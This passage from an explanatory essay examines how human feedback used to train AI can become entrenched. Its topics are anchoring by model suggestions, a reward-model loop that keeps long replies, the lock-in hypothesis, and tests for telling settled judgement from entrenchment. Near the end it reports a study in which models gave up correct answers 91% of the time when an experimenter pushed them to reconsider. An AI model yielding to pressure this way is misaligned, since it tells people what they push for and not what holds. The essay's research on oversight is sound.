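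The new labels would also make the old model look good. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding the right labels and avoiding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people chose unaided and 0.79 against those they chose after seeing its suggestions. Llama, a second model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Conclusions about the conversations changed too. The theme "basing decisions on data" applied to four excerpts without suggestions and 19 with them.

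People who saw suggestions reported more confidence but didn't work faster. Their failure rate on questions that tested basic understanding didn't change significantly, so careless clicking probably isn't the whole explanation.

The main doubt is whether the suggestions made the labels worse. The themes were vague and the workers had no special knowledge, so GPT-4's suggestions may sometimes have included a theme they had missed. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts might resist the suggestions more. An adviser with years of housing work may have firmer views on a missing rule than an online worker has on "resilience, connection and hope", but could be just as easy to sway on tone or length.

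Delaying suggestions can preserve their benefit. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what texts reveal about their writers, annotators saw the model's answer only after recording their own. An expert later reviewed cases where people and the model disagreed. The model had caught some things people missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

The project didn't compare this with showing the answer first, so it doesn't show how much influence the delay prevented. Also, if the adviser and the model both still judge replies by the March standard, they will agree, and nobody will look at those replies again because only disagreements are reviewed.

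### Relabelling only what the current policy writes

Even an adviser who sees no old verdicts can judge only the replies they are shown. If the charity has trained its policy to write long replies, nearly all of them will be long, and comparing them will reveal little about whether the adviser still prefers long ones.

Suppose a share p of the policy's replies are long, and the charity draws the two replies in each pair independently. The chance that a pair contains one long reply and one short one is

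2p(1 − p)

For 500 pairs, this gives:

| Share of replies that are long | Expected pairs with one long and one short reply |
|---|---|
| 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | about 10 |
| 1,500 long for every short | fewer than 1 |

The last row uses the odds that came out of the earlier example, in which a policy trained hard on outdated labels.

If 99% of replies are long and the adviser now picks the short reply 70% of the time when there is a choice, the 500 comparisons would contain about seven votes for short replies and three for long ones. That is weak evidence, compatible with a true preference anywhere from 35% to 93%. The other 490 pairs don't offer a choice between short and long, so they provide no evidence about which is better.

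Long replies won 80% of the charity's 3,000 comparisons from March. If the charity adds the ten useful pairs, that share falls only to 79.8%. It would need about 4,500 useful pairs to reverse the reward model's preference for long replies, and at this rate it would have to collect about 227,000 comparisons to get them.

The retrained reward model still gives longer replies higher scores, so the next policy also writes long replies, and the next round of labels has the same gap. The charity could relabel every month and never find out that the adviser's preference had changed.

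If each comparison deliberately paired a long reply with a short one, all 500 would be useful. The long replies' share would then fall to about 73%, so the charity would still need to give the March labels less weight. It could get the short replies from an older model or another supplier, or by asking the current policy to be brief.

This calculation overstates the problem for teams that already mix replies from several models. The loop also applies mainly to comparisons, because an adviser who must pick the better of two long replies cannot indicate that both are too long. An adviser who marks replies as pass or fail can fail each long reply, and one who writes comments can simply say "too long". Even then, an adviser who never sees a good short reply may not realise that length is the problem.

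### The lock-in hypothesis

The adviser and the model can also influence each other. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs. They expect this loop to make people's views less varied and sometimes to entrench a false belief.

Their mathematical model has one AI and a group of people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each makes noisy observations of their own and also hears what others believe. With one person and one AI, their confidence at each step is

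person's confidence = confidence from own observations + λ₂ × AI's last confidence

AI's confidence = confidence from own observations + λ₁ × person's last confidence

Here λ₁ is how far the AI trusts the person, and λ₂ is how far the person trusts the AI. A value of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value.

The person mistakenly treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it already includes the person's own. After one round trip, the person's old confidence comes back multiplied by λ₁λ₂. After 20 round trips, an early opinion has almost seven times its original weight if this product is 1.1, and about an eighth if it's 0.9. New observations add confidence only at a steady rate, so the early opinion overwhelms them if the product is above 1.

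With N participants, one of them the AI, the condition for lock-in is

(N − 1) λ₁λ₂ > 1

Qiu and colleagues prove that above this threshold the group has no chance of settling on the true number, and that at or below it the group is certain to do so. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to exceed the threshold.

They then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which was given everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group's views converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived from outside. The simulation shows that lock-in can happen under those conditions, which may not hold for real users.

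Qiu and colleagues' data on real use are mixed. They analysed a year of conversations from WildChat, a public record of people using ChatGPT through another website, and measured how varied the users' ideas were. For ideas about morality, politics or religion, variety decreased over time among GPT-4 users but increased among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and say they aren't sure why the drops occurred.

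The hypothesis applies only loosely to one adviser. With one person and one AI, λ₁λ₂ must exceed 1, so at least one of them must weight the other's opinion more than its stated confidence deserves. An adviser who checks replies against the law is unlikely to do that. If 20 advisers shared one model, trust of about 0.23 in each direction would be enough.

The model also assumes that a true number exists. This suits a question such as how long the notice period is, but it fits less well when the adviser is deciding how warm a reply should be, since there may be no correct answer for the feedback to obscure. The variety of topics that thousands of users write about is also a poor measure of whether one person's standard has become fixed.

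The double counting is still a useful warning. When a model trained on the adviser's March labels agrees with the adviser in November, the charity does not have a second, independent opinion.

### When stability is a good sign

A standard may stay the same because it's right. The adviser should go on failing replies that give the wrong notice period, however many times the charity asks. Advisers who have thought hard about a criterion also shouldn't have to defend it in every round, and tenants with similar problems can fairly expect similar advice.

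Deliberately protecting old judgements can also help. When Asgari and colleagues had models revise rubrics, freezing the checks that came from human labels stopped the models from deleting a useful one. But freezing also preserves people's mistakes. A rubric based on labels from before the housing adviser started looking up rules might accept any rule that sounded plausible, and freezing it would preserve that error. The charity could avoid this by letting only the adviser, not the models, change the check, and recording the date and reason for each change.

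Looking too hard for entrenchment also carries a risk. If people form some preferences while answering, asking the same question in a new way may create a new preference instead of revealing a suppressed one. If a verdict changes when the charity shuffles the queue, it depends on the procedure, but the verdict from the shuffled queue isn't necessarily the right one.

### Telling entrenchment from settled judgement

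Repeating a label proves little, because an adviser would do so under either explanation. The charity has to change something that shouldn't matter to a settled judgement and see whether the verdict changes:

| What the charity changes | If the judgement is settled | If it's entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the old verdicts | The adviser mostly repeats them | Agreement with them falls |
| Asks people who haven't seen the old labels or drafts | They mostly accept the standard once they hear the reasons | They see little reason for it |
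| Adds replies the current policy wouldn't write | The same preferences hold | New preferences or criteria appear |
| Changes the order of the replies | Verdicts stay about the same | Verdicts depend on what came first |

Blind regrading is the easiest check to run. The charity could have the adviser regrade 200 replies from March, with the old verdict shown on a random half. Suppose the adviser repeats 92 of the 100 visible verdicts and 74 of the 100 hidden ones. The difference of 18 points, give or take about ten, estimates how much seeing the old verdict influences the new one. The adviser may remember some of the replies, though, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

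Schroeder and colleagues effectively ran a large test of this remedy, since their control group didn't see the suggestions, and hiding them made a big difference. But the suggestions were a model's labels, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly people follow verdicts they believe are their own.

Results from new overseers are harder to interpret. Competent people often disagree, as Parry and colleagues found when search researchers relabelled a collection. A colleague's rejection of the adviser's standard therefore doesn't prove that the standard is entrenched. It would help to show the old verdicts to half of the new overseers and hide them from the rest. If only those who saw the verdicts reproduced them, seeing them would be the cause.

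The new overseers must also be independent of each other and of the first. Ariely and colleagues ran auctions in which groups of six to eight students bid the payment they would accept to hear the unpleasant noise. Bids within each group converged over nine rounds, but groups that had started with a high number still bid far more than those that had started with a low one. Winners received an average of 59 cents per noise in the high groups and 8 cents in the low ones. Advisers who discuss their verdicts could similarly converge on whatever they saw first, and advisers who work under the same strain could share the bias that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe.

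A language model doesn't necessarily judge afresh either. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes a test in which five models judged pairs of summaries written by the same language model. When the prompt attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of system, the judges moved between 29% and 51% of their probability towards the verdict the labels favoured. One alternative prompt increased the effect for every judge, while another gave the best protection against it.

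Wu found a related weakness in fifteen models, most of which stronger models have since overtaken. When the experimenter calmly told the models they had chosen an answer they hadn't, nine of them almost always objected. But when the experimenter said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. A charity that uses a model to regrade replies should therefore keep the March verdicts and its own opinion out of the prompt.

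There is less evidence for the other two tests. The noise experiments show that changing the order can reveal an arbitrary starting point, at least for prices. The closest evidence on replies from outside the current policy is the *PEARL* simulation, in which methods that kept trying alternatives recovered faster after preferences changed. Wu suggests having people state their criteria before they choose, but didn't test this. Stating criteria first might even strengthen an early framing, by giving people a written commitment to stay consistent with.

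The tests can also give conflicting results. An adviser might repeat every verdict blind, in any order and on unfamiliar replies, while a colleague who has never seen the March labels rejects the standard. The charity would then have good evidence that the adviser really holds the standard. More relabelling by the same adviser wouldn't resolve the dispute, because the two want different things from a reply and someone at the charity has to choose which standard to use.
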